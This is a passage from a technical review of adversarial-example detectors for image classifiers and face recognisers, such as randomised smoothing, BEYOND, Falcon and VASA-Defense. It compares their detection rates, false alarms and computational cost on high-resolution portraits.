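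The score can miss attacks that barely cross the decision boundary. If the model gives the true and false classes 50% each, and squeezing restores full certainty in the true class, the score is only 1. The thresholds were 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet, so the detector would miss the attack even though squeezing had undone it. Xu and colleagues avoided such cases by tuning their attacks to produce confident errors. This weakness may partly explain why Shen and colleagues caught only 5.6% of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 with feature squeezing, though their networks and attack settings also differed.

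A filter size that works on small images may be too small for larger ones. A 2 by 2 window spans 1/16 of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but only 1/512 of the width of a 1024-pixel portrait. If a face recogniser shrinks the portrait about ninefold before processing it, a filter this small would hardly change the recogniser's input.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing (RS) adds different random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. It was designed to classify attacked images correctly, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a robustness guarantee for it in 2019. Shen and colleagues turned the method into a detector by checking whether the label changes, which takes about 1,000 calls to the model per image.

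Detectors use so many copies because some votes are close. If 55% of an image's noisy copies receive one label and 45% another, a vote over 11 copies picks the less common label about 37% of the time. This falls to about 16% with 101 copies and to under 0.1% with 1,001. A detector could avoid most of these classifier calls by stopping whenever the first few dozen copies agree.

On CIFAR-10, RS caught between 67% and 82% of adversarial images, depending on the attack. If decision boundaries were flat, it would have caught none, because more than half of the noisy copies would always keep the false label. The region with the false label must therefore often be thin enough that random noise easily moves an image out of it.

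RS also flagged 12% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Shen and colleagues could not adjust this rate to 5% because RS checks only whether the label changes, so it has no threshold to set. Scoring each image by the share of copies that keep its label would provide a threshold.

### Comparing an image with its neighbours

In *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) propose BEYOND, a detector that makes 50 altered copies of an image, called its neighbours. They found that colour changes and rotation were the most effective alterations. A second network processes the image and all its neighbours. It was trained without labels to produce similar internal vectors for altered versions of the same picture.

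BEYOND then counts how many neighbours the second network assigns to the class that the protected model chose for the original. It also counts how many neighbours have vectors close to the original's, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If either count falls below its threshold, BEYOND flags the image.

He and colleagues measured detection at a 5% false positive rate, with attack budgets of 8 steps.

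| Attack | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 86.2% | 89.8% | 61.1% |
| PGD | 82.8% | 85.9% | 89.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.5% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| AutoAttack | 93.4% | 90.9% | 84.3% |

Detection was similar on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have images of the same size, even though CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. On ImageNet, detection fell for three attacks and rose for PGD. ImageNet differs from the CIFAR datasets in both image size and number of classes, so these figures can't separate the effects of the two.

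BEYOND calls the protected model once but its own network 51 times. If that network is a ResNet-50 and processes images at full size, a 1024 by 1024 portrait would take about 4.3 trillion multiplications, or 0.2 seconds at 20 trillion a second. That is about 1/90 of the estimate for Defense-GAN's full search. He et al. found that using more than 50 neighbours brought little improvement, and they suggest using fewer where computation needs to be limited.

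Obtaining the second network may be the harder part. He and colleagues used a ready-made one for ImageNet. Kaul and colleagues left BEYOND out of their ImageNet tests because training such a network would have taken too much computation. When they rebuilt BEYOND for CIFAR-10, its AUROC against PGD was 0.72, compared with the 0.99 that He and colleagues report. The second network's training may therefore greatly affect detection performance, although the protected models and attack settings also differed.

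### Falcon's tailored noise

Random noise can change a model's label for a clean image as well as for an adversarial one. Falcon, a detector that Shen and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, is designed to choose noise that changes the model's predictions only for adversarial images. In one of their examples, the label for an attacked photograph of a football changed at a noise intensity of 0.1, while the clean photograph kept its label up to 2.4, so any intensity between those two would tell the images apart.

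Falcon first determines where to add noise. A compression network reduces the image to a smaller representation, and a reconstruction network rebuilds the image from it. Both networks train only on clean images, minimising the squared error. The difference between the image and its reconstruction, the residual n, consists mostly of fine detail the networks failed to reproduce. In an attacked image, it should also include much of the perturbation.

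A small third network then looks at the residual and chooses an intensity σ, which gives the altered image

x_n = x + σn.

It learns by minimising

1/σ + α‖x_n − x‖₂, with α = 0.1.

The first term rewards strong noise, which is more likely to undo an attack. The second penalises large changes, which could cause the protected model to mislabel a clean image. Neither term involves that model, so Falcon needs no access to its internals.

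Falcon calls the protected model on x and x_n and compares the confidence scores y₁ and y₂:

score = Flag + (1 − cos(y₁, y₂)).

Flag is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise, and cos is the cosine similarity. The cosine term can catch an attack that keeps its false label but loses much of its confidence. Against PGD, cosine similarity alone had an AUROC of 1.00 and the label flag alone had 0.85. Against Carlini-Wagner, cosine similarity had 0.89, the label flag 0.94, and the combined score 0.96.

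The residual contributes most of Falcon's accuracy. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes, Falcon caught 94% of AutoAttack images at a 5% false positive rate. Replacing the residual with Gaussian noise cut the detection rate to 48%. Using the same intensity for every image gave 83% at an intensity of 1.0 and 75% at 0.5.

Falcon would probably need retuning for larger images. Since x_n − x = σn, its training loss is lowest when σ = 1/√(α‖n‖₂). If the typical residual per pixel stays the same, ‖n‖₂ is four times as large at 1024 by 1024 as at 256 by 256, so this σ is half as large. The noise at each pixel would then be half as strong only because the image has more pixels. Dividing α by four would correct this.

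### The cost of each call

Shen and colleagues timed these detectors with a ResNet-50 on their own machine and with Baidu's commercial image-recognition service. The last column of the table shows the local times multiplied by 16. This scaling is based on the assumptions that the local tests used 256 by 256 images and that every network would process the 1024 by 1024 image at full size.

| Detector | Calls to the protected model | Local time | Time through Baidu | Local time at 1024 × 1024 (estimate) |
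|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 4 | 0.01 s | 2.8 s | 0.16 s |
| MagNet | 2 | 0.18 s | 1.4 s | 2.9 s |
| Falcon | 2 | 0.20 s | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |
| RS | about 1,000 | 4.0 s | 700 s | 64 s |

Feature squeezing is 20 times as fast as Falcon when the protected model runs locally, because Falcon spends most of its time in its own networks. When the model is called through Baidu, each call takes about 0.7 seconds, and Falcon is faster because it makes fewer calls. RS takes nearly 12 minutes per image, which is too slow for almost any online service. Sending many copies at once would shorten the wait, but the service would still have to process a thousand images for every one a user submits.

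If the protected model shrinks every input to a fixed size, a large image lengthens each call only by the time needed to shrink it and, if necessary, upload it. RS would then still take close to 4 seconds locally. Falcon's networks would still take longer for a large image unless they also worked on the shrunken version.

### Accuracy at 32 and 256 pixels

Shen and colleagues claim that extra detail makes MagNet, feature squeezing and RS less accurate at high resolution, but their own results mostly don't support this. CIFAR-10 and their ImageNet-10 set both have ten classes, but CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 and ImageNet-10 images are 256 by 256. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-10, feature squeezing's detection rate for VNI-FGSM, a fixed-budget attack designed to transfer between models, rose from 10.35% to 61.48%. MagNet's rate rose from 67.96% to 82.10% for PGD but fell from 83.84% to 71.20%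 for Carlini-Wagner. RS's rate for VNI-FGSM fell slightly, from 77.25% to 73.99%.

The next table shows detection rates averaged over all ten attacks tested. The false positive rate is 5% unless the table gives another figure.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | ImageNet, 10 classes, 256 × 256 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes, 256 × 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 15% | 64% | 54% |
| MagNet | 58% | 62% | 54% |
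| RS | 76% (12% false positives) | 75% (10%) | 59% (10%) |
| BEYOND | 85% | 89% | 75% |
| Falcon | 91% | 97% | 92% |

With ten classes, no detector did clearly worse on the larger images. RS caught slightly fewer attacks but also raised fewer false alarms. Increasing the number of classes from 10 to 1,000 at the same image size lowered every detector's average score, and feature squeezing, MagNet and RS scored lower on each of the ten attacks.

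Detection rates may have fallen because the protected model was less accurate, rather than as a direct result of the larger number of classes. The model was 98.75% accurate with ten classes and 78.80% with 1,000. A less accurate model probably places more clean images near a decision boundary, where harmless alterations change their labels too. The 1,000-class set also had fewer training images per class, but a shortage of training data for the detectors can't be the whole explanation, because RS has no detector to train and its detection rate still fell by 16 percentage points.

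The improvement from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-10 is also hard to attribute to image size, because the protected model was more accurate on ImageNet-10 and three of the ten attacks could make larger changes to each pixel value there. Those three attacks had an L2 limit of 1 on CIFAR-10, which allows a typical change of about 4.6 steps per pixel value on the 0–255 scale, and a limit of 16 on ImageNet-10, which allows about 9.2.

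Kaul and colleagues' results also show that feature squeezing does not generally get worse on ImageNet. Its AUROC was higher there than on CIFAR-10 for four of six attacks, including PGD (0.73 against 0.69). MagNet's AUROC was lower on ImageNet for four of the six, but it was already close to 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

### Results on faces

Shen and colleagues don't give the image size for their face test with 100 people from CelebA. CelebA's standard aligned photographs are 178 by 218 pixels, which is about 1/27 of the pixels in a 1024 by 1024 portrait. CelebA also averages only about 20 photographs per person, so it is unclear how they obtained 500 for each of the 100 people.

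| Detector | Attacks caught on CelebA, lowest to highest | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 40% to 52% | 5% |
| MagNet | 50% to 69% | 5% |
| BEYOND | 64% to 73% | 5% |
| RS | 60% to 70% | 24% |
| Falcon | 89% to 98% | 5% |

RS flagged almost one clean face in four, perhaps because random noise hides the small differences between one person and another. Falcon did far better, but only after training on faces. On CelebA, a version trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes caught about a third of AutoAttack images, and a version trained on CIFAR-10 caught 6%. The attackers in these tests did not know about the detectors. Against some attackers who did, Falcon's detection rate on ImageNet fell to about 52%.

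For face recognisers, a detector can compare embeddings instead of labels. In *一种利用变分辨率敏感度不一致性的对抗性人脸检测方法*, 刘, 黄 and 汪 (2025) resize the face to several scales and apply either super-resolution, as PuriFlow does, or wavelet denoising. Wavelet denoising splits the image into patterns of different sizes and shrinks the weakest ones, which are likely to be noise. The detector then uses cosine similarity to measure how far each alteration moves the face's embedding.

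刘 and colleagues set the threshold at one standard deviation above the mean of these changes on 1,000 clean faces from the same dataset. They tested six fixed-budget attacks, including FGSM and PGD, on LFW and CelebA-HQ. Detection accuracy was at least 90.4% in every test, but with equal numbers of clean and attacked faces, 90.4% accuracy could still mean a false positive rate of up to 19%. If the changes were normally distributed, the threshold would flag about 16% of clean faces.

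刘 and colleagues shrank the 1024 by 1024 CelebA-HQ portraits to 112 by 112 before attacking them, so their results apply to small images. They included no minimum-norm attacks. They acknowledge that super-resolution takes a lot of computation. Their network is convolutional, so a 1024 by 1024 input would take about 84 times as much computation as a 112 by 112 one.

### Rounding pixels to prime numbers

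Kaul and colleagues propose a more elaborate detector. It multiplies each pixel value by 10^k and moves the result up or down to a neighbouring prime number, depending on a secret bit for that position. With k = 2, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which moves to 37 or 41 and is then scaled back to 0.37 or 0.41.

The detector compares an image's neighbours in two spaces, the protected model's internal vectors and the rounded pixels, instead of comparing predictions. An attack should move an image towards the wrong class in the first space but have less effect in the second. The detector finds the nearest reference images in each space and compares the two groups' labels and internal distances. A classifier trained on clean and attacked images then labels the image clean or attacked, so the method also belongs partly with the trained classifiers.

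On ImageNet, Kaul and colleagues' detector was 95.6% to 97.8% accurate against six attacks, compared with 88.2% to 95.4% for EPS-AD. They call these images high-resolution, but the protected model was a ResNet-18, which usually takes 224 by 224 inputs. They measured speed and memory only on 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 images.

| Detector | Time per CIFAR-10 image | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Prime rounding | 0.120 s | 2.04 GB |
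| BEYOND | 0.152 s | 0.60 GB |
| EPS-AD | 0.115 s | 11.80 GB |
| Feature squeezing | 0.005 s | 0.17 GB |

The explanation that rounding absorbs small perturbations is doubtful. With k = 4, one step on the 0-to-255 scale is about 39 units, and the largest gap between primes below 10,000 is 36, so any change of a whole step gives a different prime. Accuracy stayed between about 95.4% and 95.7% as k went from 3 to 8, so absorption can't be the main reason the detector works.

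Kaul and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the difference between the scores of clean and attacked images. One term raises the bound in proportion to d, the number of pixel values. But the bound also subtracts a term for the spread of clean images among the rounded pixels, and under their analysis that term can also grow in proportion to d. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee better detection at 1024 by 1024 than at smaller sizes.

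Like EPS-AD, the search among rounded pixels would need much more memory on large images because each reference image has as many values as the submitted image.

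## Comparing predictions across edited versions of a 1024 by 1024 face

A detector called VASA-Defense combines reconstruction with a comparison of predictions. It encodes a portrait with a generative model, renders copies in which the person smiles slightly more or less, and checks whether a classifier gives them all the same name. *Adversarial Defense by Latent Style Transformations* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) described the first version, and Wang and colleagues published a longer account in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2022. On portraits from FFHQ, whose native resolution is 1024 by 1024, the detector caught 92% of Carlini-Wagner attacks with 0.7% false positives. But the result is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues do not give the classifier's input size or the number of people it had to tell apart.

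### Why the detector does not compare pixels

Wang and colleagues attribute earlier detectors' trouble with large images partly to the complexity of rebuilding and altering them. They also say that a clean portrait may have as large a reconstruction error as one altered by a strong minimum-norm attack. The second reason seems more important, since MagNet's small autoencoder needs little computation but still did poorly on varied images.

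Wang and colleagues also criticise detectors that rotate or rescale the image, because an attacker can predict these changes and each change tends to suit only some datasets. Their own edits change a person's expression, head angle or how wide the eyes are open.

### Encoding a portrait

The StyleGAN2 generator starts from 512 random numbers, which a small network turns into a vector w of the same length. The generator then builds the image from a 4 by 4 grid, doubling its width and height until it reaches 1024 by 1024. It has two layers at each of the nine sizes, and w controls all 18 layers by rescaling their channels. The layers at 4 and 8 pixels mostly determine the face's shape and pose. Those at 16 and 32 pixels determine the expression and the details of the eyes, nose and mouth, and the remaining layers add colour and fine detail.

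VASA-Defense gives each layer its own vector, so the latent code for a face has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. According to *Transferable Adversarial Facial Images for Privacy Protection* (2024), separate vectors reproduce the photograph better and can represent more faces accurately than a single shared vector, but they are harder to edit cleanly.

An encoder that mirrors the generator makes a first estimate of the code. It computes the mean and standard deviation of every channel at each layer, then combines these statistics into the code with a learned weighted sum. Wang and colleagues train the encoder against a discriminator, which receives an image paired with a code and learns to distinguish whether the pair came from the encoder or the generator.

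The detector then refines the estimate with 700 steps of gradient search. Defense-GAN searches for a code in a similar way, but from random starting points. VASA-Defense minimises

λ_P · LPIPS(G(w, b), x) + λ_M ‖G(w, b) − x‖² + α · R(b),

where x is the submitted portrait and G(w, b) is the reconstruction. LPIPS measures how differently a trained image network responds to two pictures, and the detector shrinks both to 256 by 256 before computing it. The second term is the squared pixel error.

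The search also adjusts b, a set of 17 noise grids that the generator uses to draw freckles, single hairs and other irregular detail. The penalty R(b) increases when neighbouring noise values are similar, which makes it harder for the grids to store a copy of the picture.

At 1024 by 1024, the noise grids hold about 2.8 million values, almost as many as the 3.1 million in the portrait. The grids help the copies look like the person, but they could also store part of an adversarial perturbation, which often resembles random noise. The edited copies might then keep the false label, and the detector would miss the attack.

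### Finding a smile in the latent codes

To edit an expression, the developer needs the direction in latent space that corresponds to smiling. Wang and colleagues suggest labeling a set of portraits with a commercial service such as Microsoft's Azure face analysis. They split the portraits at the median smile score and fit a logistic regression to predict each portrait's half from its latent code. The regression's weights form the direction s.

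The detector makes each edited copy by moving a short way along this direction:

wᵢ = w* + γᵢ s, xᵢ = G(wᵢ, b).

Here w* is the refined code and γᵢ is a random amount between −ησ and ησ, where σ is the spread of the style in the labelled portraits. The default η is 25%, so the edits are slight. Wang and colleagues usually made 1,000 edited copies per portrait and found that one style direction was enough.

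### From edited copies to a decision

The classifier C labels the original and all m copies. The consistency score is the share of copies that keep the original's label:

c(x) = (number of copies with C(xᵢ) = C(x)) / m.

In an invented example with five copies, a classifier labels Anna's clean portrait "Anna". An attacker then alters the portrait so that the classifier labels it "Carla".

| Change in smile | Label from the clean portrait | Label from the attacked portrait |
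|---|---|---|
| −0.25σ | Anna | Anna |
| −0.10σ | Anna | Beth |
| none | Anna | Anna |
| +0.10σ | Anna | Carla |
| +0.25σ | Anna | Anna |
| Copies that keep the original's label | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

At a 90% threshold, the detector accepts the clean portrait and flags the attacked one. The detector checks only whether each copy's label stayed the same, so it makes no difference that one copy's new label was "Beth".

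The row with no change in smile is a plain reconstruction, and in this example it alone would have exposed the attack. When Wang and colleagues cut η from 25% to 10%, the detector still caught more than 85% of attacks, so much of its accuracy may come from reconstructing the face, as in MagNet's comparison of predictions, rather than from changing the smile.

The basic version of the detector needs only clean images. The developer computes consistency scores for a set of clean portraits and chooses a threshold that rejects a small share of them. With 2,000 portraits and a target rejection rate of 0.7%, about 14 would fall below the threshold.

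A trained variant keeps the individual results instead of only their average. It records a 1 for each copy that keeps the label and a 0 for each that doesn't, and passes this list to a small neural network trained on clean and attacked images. The variant has a separate output for each label the classifier can give. It could learn, for example, that copies of some people's faces change label more often than copies of others'.

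### Detection and false alarms on faces

Wang and colleagues trained the generative model on 20,000 FFHQ portraits. They tested the detector on 5,000 clean portraits and 5,000 successfully attacked ones, and used another 2,000 clean portraits to set its threshold. The protected classifier was VGG-16, an older convolutional network that they had trained further to identify faces. It was 94.7% accurate on clean portraits.

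The attackers knew the classifier but not the detector. Their FGSM attack could change each pixel value by up to about 13 on the 0-to-255 scale, and their repeated version by up to about 2.5. They also used DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and attacks that limited the total L2 change. The detector caught more than 90% of the images from each attack.

If 1 portrait in 1,000 were adversarial, then at the Carlini-Wagner result of 92% detection and 0.7% false positives, about 12% of flagged portraits would be adversarial. Wang and colleagues also give a stricter setting, with about 90% detection and 0.01% false positives, at which about 90% of flagged portraits would be adversarial. But their test set of 5,000 clean portraits is too small to confirm a 0.01% false positive rate, which would produce only 0.5 false positives on average. Even if the detector flagged none of the clean portraits, the true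 rate could be as high as 0.06%.

Other figures in the same paper are less favourable. In a comparison with adversarial training, VASA-Defense was 92.16% accurate on attacked faces but only 90.92% on clean ones. If the second figure is the share of clean faces it accepted, the false positive rate was about 9%, and only about 1% of the faces it flagged would have been attacked. When Wang and colleagues set the threshold using FGSM images and tested it on PGD images, detection on faces fell from about 90% to 85%.

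They also compared VASA-Defense with earlier methods on the same faces.

| Attack on FFHQ faces | No defence | VASA-Defense | MagNet | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 25.6% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 32.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 92.9% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| DeepFool | 2.1% | 93.8% | 53.4% | 30.1% |

The paper calls these figures classifier accuracy, but 99.9% is higher than the classifier's accuracy on clean portraits. A flagged attack probably counts as a correct decision in the VASA-Defense figures, as it does in MagNet's headline results. If the Defense-GAN figures include only correct labels after purification, the comparison is unfair to Defense-GAN.

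### Restoring the correct label

To detect an attack, the edits only need to remove the false label, but to purify the image they must also restore the true one. Wang and colleagues show one portrait under repeated fixed-budget attacks. All the edited copies regained the true label after some of the attacks, but only some copies did after others.

They found that restoring the correct image was more feasible at low resolution. Their smaller photographs showed cats at 256 by 256 and cars at 512 by 512, so the subject as well as the size may explain the difference.

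Wang and colleagues also report that reconstruction restored the correct label for almost all clean images that the detector had wrongly flagged. A system could therefore avoid rejecting genuine users by classifying the reconstruction of every flagged portrait. But it would then also have to accept reconstructions of attacked portraits, some of which would still be labelled incorrectly.

### The size of the attacked images

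The portraits and the generated copies are 1024 by 1024, but the attack may have used images of another size. VGG-16 normally takes 224 by 224 inputs. It halves the width and height five times, and its next layer is built for the resulting 7 by 7 grid. A 1024 by 1024 input would produce a 32 by 32 grid, so the developer would have to shrink the grid or replace the layer.

Wang and colleagues don't say whether they changed the network or shrank the portraits, and their timing test used 224 by 224 faces. If they attacked shrunken portraits and then enlarged them for the encoder, the perturbation had about 1/21 as many values as one made at full size. Enlarging the portraits would also have smoothed the perturbation.

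Image size matters especially for one of the L2 attacks because its limit applies to the total change across the image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a total L2 change of 0.5 allows a typical change of 0.33 steps per value at 224 by 224, but only 0.07 steps at 1024 by 1024. If the attack spread its changes evenly across the portrait, saving it as an ordinary image file would erase them.

The 92% detection rate is therefore good evidence that the method can work on portraits that start at 1024 by 1024, but weaker evidence that it can detect perturbations added at that size.

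### Where the identities came from

FFHQ has no labels identifying the people in its photographs, as Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) note in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*. NVIDIA lists the photographer, licence and facial landmark positions for each picture, and says that developers should not use the dataset for facial recognition. Wang and colleagues must have obtained their identity labels in some other way, which they do not explain.

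Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IdentiFace*, tried to reconstruct the identities of people in FFHQ. They selected 25,839 front-facing portraits and grouped those that a face recogniser matched to the same person. This produced 21,857 groups, at least 82% of which contained only one portrait. A classifier would be hard to train and test on so many people with so few pictures of each, so Wang and colleagues may have used a small number of people, or classes that were not individual identities.

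The false positive rate rises with the number of people in the system. Suppose each wrong person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring higher than the right one on any edited copy of a clean portrait, independently of the others. With 10 people, a copy would change label about 0.1% of the time. With 10,000 people, it would do so about 63% of the time, and a threshold that requires most copies to agree would reject many clean portraits. Real chances aren't independent, but a larger collection is more likely to include a near-lookalike.

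### Running time

Training the full model for 1024 by 1024 images took about six days on eight V100 graphics processors, compared with four days for 512 by 512 and three for 256 by 256. The developer has to do this only once for each kind of image.

Wang and colleagues found that 200 edited copies of a portrait were enough to catch at least 90% of attacks. They report a time of about 0.12 seconds per 224 by 224 face on a laptop with an 8-gigabyte graphics processor, and they describe it as the time for running the generator forwards. They don't mention the 700 steps needed to fit the latent code.

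The next table estimates the time for a 1024 by 1024 portrait, using the same assumptions about the generator and the processor as the Defense-GAN estimate. The classifier is a VGG-16 at 224 by 224, which needs about 15.5 billion multiplications per copy. The estimate leaves out the network that computes LPIPS.

| Step | 200 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the latent code | 6.6 s | 6.6 s |
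| Rendering the copies | 0.9 s | 4.7 s |
| Classifying the copies | 0.2 s | 0.8 s |
| Total | 7.7 s | 12.1 s |

With 200 copies, fitting the code takes most of the time, and more processors would barely speed it up because each step depends on the previous one. Fewer steps might be enough. Nie and colleagues fitted StyleGAN2 codes to attacked faces as a baseline for their diffusion method, and found that the recovered images changed little after 500 steps. Stopping then would save about 2 seconds per portrait.

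VASA-Defense would take around 8 seconds, several times faster than the estimate for EPS-AD at this size but much slower than OSCP, which purifies an image in 0.5 seconds.

### Wang and colleagues' white-box tests

Wang and colleagues also tested the detector against attackers who knew about it. The strongest attack changes the image until the classifier mislabels it, then adjusts the image to make the detector's score look normal. Whenever the true label comes back, the attack returns to fooling the classifier. Against this attack, the trained variants detected more than 80% of adversarial faces, with fewer than 20% false positives. On handwritten digits, they detected more than 98%, with fewer than 10% false positives.

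At a false positive rate close to 20% and 1 attack in 1,000, only about 0.4% of the detector's flags would be genuine.

Another test used expectation over transformation, which averages the attack's gradients over many random versions of the defence to reduce the effect of the randomness. Fewer than 20% of these attacks succeeded against the protected system, compared with about 99% against the classifier alone with the same perturbation budget. The attack also needed four times as much memory. Making more edited copies improved detection.

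Wang and colleagues attribute this resistance to randomness in the generator's noise and in the edits, which makes the gradient hard to estimate. The resistance may come more from the difficulty of running the attack than from the strength of the detector. The trained variant receives a list of ones and zeros, which usually stays the same after a tiny change to a pixel, so gradient descent gets no information about how to change the image. An attacker could replace the list with the classifier's continuous scores, and the 700-step search with a single pass through the encoder. Both substitutes have usable gradients, so this attack might succeed more often.

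### One generator for each kind of image

A generator trained on faces can't encode a car or a street. Wang and colleagues trained separate models for faces, cats, cars and handwritten digits, and they say the main obstacles to a model that covers several kinds of image are the amount of data and computation it would need. Someone also has to choose an edit that doesn't affect the label. Wang and colleagues changed the fur colour of cats and the headlights of cars, but the fur edit would be a bad choice for a classifier that identifies breeds.

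Even among faces, the method works best on portraits like those in the training set. A system that receives ordinary phone pictures would need to align and crop them as NVIDIA did for FFHQ. An unusual hat, a hand across the chin or strong side lighting could make the reconstruction worse.

Errors in the encoding cause false alarms when they change the features that identify someone. If the generator slightly narrows a user's nose, every edited copy has the same mistake, so making more copies does not help. The smile direction may also change other traits that correlate with smiling in the labelled set, such as apparent age.

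Small changes to a photograph can also disrupt the encoding. *UnGANable* (2022) describes a tool that makes such changes to protect people's photographs from GAN-based editing. It worked against methods that search for a code directly and those that, like VASA-Defense, start from an encoder's estimate. More search steps only slightly reduced its effect. VASA-Defense might therefore reconstruct a different face from a protected photograph and flag a harmless image, although nobody appears to have tested this.

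### Using the method with a face recogniser

VASA-Defense needs a classifier with a fixed list of labels. Most face recognisers are open-set, so they must also handle people who were not in their training data, and they compare embeddings rather than assign labels. According to Parlayıcı and colleagues, deployed systems align the face to a template, crop it, and compare embeddings by cosine similarity.

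A developer could adapt the detector by checking how many edited copies still match the claimed person. The threshold for a match would have to suit both the recogniser and the crop. On CelebA-HQ, Parlayıcı and colleagues found that accepting 1% of pairs of different people required a threshold of 0.191 for one recogniser and 0.420 for another, both with aligned crops. For a third recogniser, the threshold was 0.275 with aligned crops and 0.438 with whole images shrunk to the input size.

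Suppose the match threshold is 0.275. An impersonator's photograph has a similarity of 0.45 to the victim's enrolled portrait, and its edited copies have similarities of about 0.10. The copies no longer match, so the detector flags the attack. A genuine user whose enrolled portrait is ten years old might have a similarity of only 0.30. If encoding lowers this to 0.25, the detector flags the user too.

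Measuring how far the similarity drops, instead of counting failed matches, would separate these two cases, because the impersonator's similarity falls by 0.35 and the genuine user's by 0.05. 刘 and colleagues' detector also measures how far the embedding moves, but it uses super-resolution and denoising instead of edited expressions. Nobody appears to have tested StyleGAN2 edits together with embeddings at 1024 by 1024.

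### Related and later work

Earlier work had already used StyleGAN edits to make classifiers more robust. *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing With Disentangled Representations* (Gowal et al., 2020) combined the latent codes of different images to create difficult variations. Wang and colleagues instead edit one chosen style when the system receives an image, so the classifier doesn't need retraining.

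No later paper appears to have repeated or directly extended the VASA-Defense experiment on 1024 by 1024 faces. Some newer detectors use similar comparisons without a face generator. *AEGIS* makes altered copies by flipping, warping, blurring or compressing the image and computes the share whose predicted label changes, which equals one minus VASA-Defense's consistency score. It combines this share with other measures, including prediction entropy and changes in the classifier's internal features. Its AUROC was 0.921 on Tiny ImageNet, whose images have 1/256 as many pixels as an FFHQ portrait.

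*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that relate images to text. It measures how an image's similarity to a set of written descriptions changes after small edits. This method could work without a separate generator for each kind of image, but general descriptions may not distinguish two people who look alike.

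## Classifiers trained to recognise adversarial images

A classifier trained on clean and attacked images can check a new image in one pass through one network, which is practical even at 1024 by 1024. Some developers train theirs on artificial noise that resembles an attack instead of on real attacks. The main difficulties are attacks unlike those in the training data and images of a different size or from a different source.

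### The cost of a single pass

One of the smallest of these detectors is part of FaceGuard, a defence for face recognisers (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020). It has four convolutional layers, each of which halves the image's width and height, and two fully connected layers. One pass takes about 169 million multiplications for the 160 by 160 faces used in the paper, and a version for 1024 by 1024 portraits would take about 6.9 billion. At 20 trillion multiplications a second, the larger version would take less than a millisecond, which is probably less time than loading the image, compared with an estimated 19 seconds for Defense-GAN's search.

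The first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every value it receives, so it would grow from 1.6 million weights to 67 million in the larger version. Developers can avoid this by averaging the last convolutional layer's output over all positions, as many larger networks do.

Larger networks are still fairly fast. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* takes about 0.05 seconds per 256 by 256 image, compared with 4 seconds for EPS-AD. If the detector's time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, it would need about 0.8 seconds at 1024 by 1024.

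### Attacks missing from the training data

In *Enhancing Generalization in Few-Shot Learning for Detecting Unknown Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list unknown attacks and high-resolution datasets among the main difficulties for detectors. In *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) tested how well a detector handles unknown attacks on CelebA-HQ faces shrunk to 256 by 256. They trained a network called XceptionNet on clean faces and faces altered by a single attack, then tested it on 1,000 faces from each of several attacks.

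| Attack used in training | FGSM caught | PGD caught | TIM caught | Adv-Makeup caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 99.9% | 49.2% | 0% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 100% | 6.8% | 0% |
| TIM | 71.3% | 85.8% | 93.2% | 0% |
| Adv-Makeup | 22.1% | 19.9% | 23.2% | 98.5% |

FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient pixel by pixel, so their perturbations look alike. TIM smooths the gradient first, which makes its perturbation coarser. Adv-Makeup uses a GAN to paint makeup onto the face. The paper gives no false positive rates for this test, so the figures of about 20% in the last row may be mostly false alarms.

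A classifier trained on FGSM images may fail even on PGD images. Deb and colleagues trained one on FGSM faces from one collection, and it failed to detect PGD faces from another. The two teams used different networks and photographs, and either difference could explain why their results disagree.

The strength of the training attack also matters. When Wang, Xian and colleagues trained a network on FGSM with a budget of 3 on the 0-to-255 scale, it caught 99.8% of attacks with a budget of 10, but a network trained on a budget of 10 caught only 0.8% of attacks with a budget of 3. Training on weaker attacks therefore works better, unless they are too weak. Training failed at a budget of 1, where the network caught about half of the weak attacks and almost none of the strong ones.

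This could be a serious problem for large images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' square-root rule implies that an attacker may need only about one thirty-second as much change per pixel at 1024 by 1024 as at 32 by 32. A detector trained on the perturbation sizes common in research could then face much smaller perturbations than any in its training data.

### FaceGuard's learned attacks

FaceGuard's answer to unknown attacks was to have a network invent new ones throughout training. A generator G receives a face x and a random vector z, and produces a perturbation. The altered face is

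x_adv = x + G(x, z).

Deb and colleagues train the generator to make the altered face's embedding as unlike the original's as possible while keeping the perturbation small. A discriminator also penalises faces that look unnatural. To stop the generator from settling on one pattern, they reward it for a large value of

‖G(x, z₁) − G(x, z₂)‖₁ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁,

which measures how much the perturbation changes when the random vector changes.

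The detector trains at the same time as the generator, on whatever the generator is currently producing. Trained this way, it was 99.8% accurate on AdvFaces, a GAN-based attack that was the most effective of the six tested. When Deb and colleagues instead trained a detector on the output of a finished generator, accuracy was 52%. A finished generator produces a narrower range of perturbations than one that is still changing.

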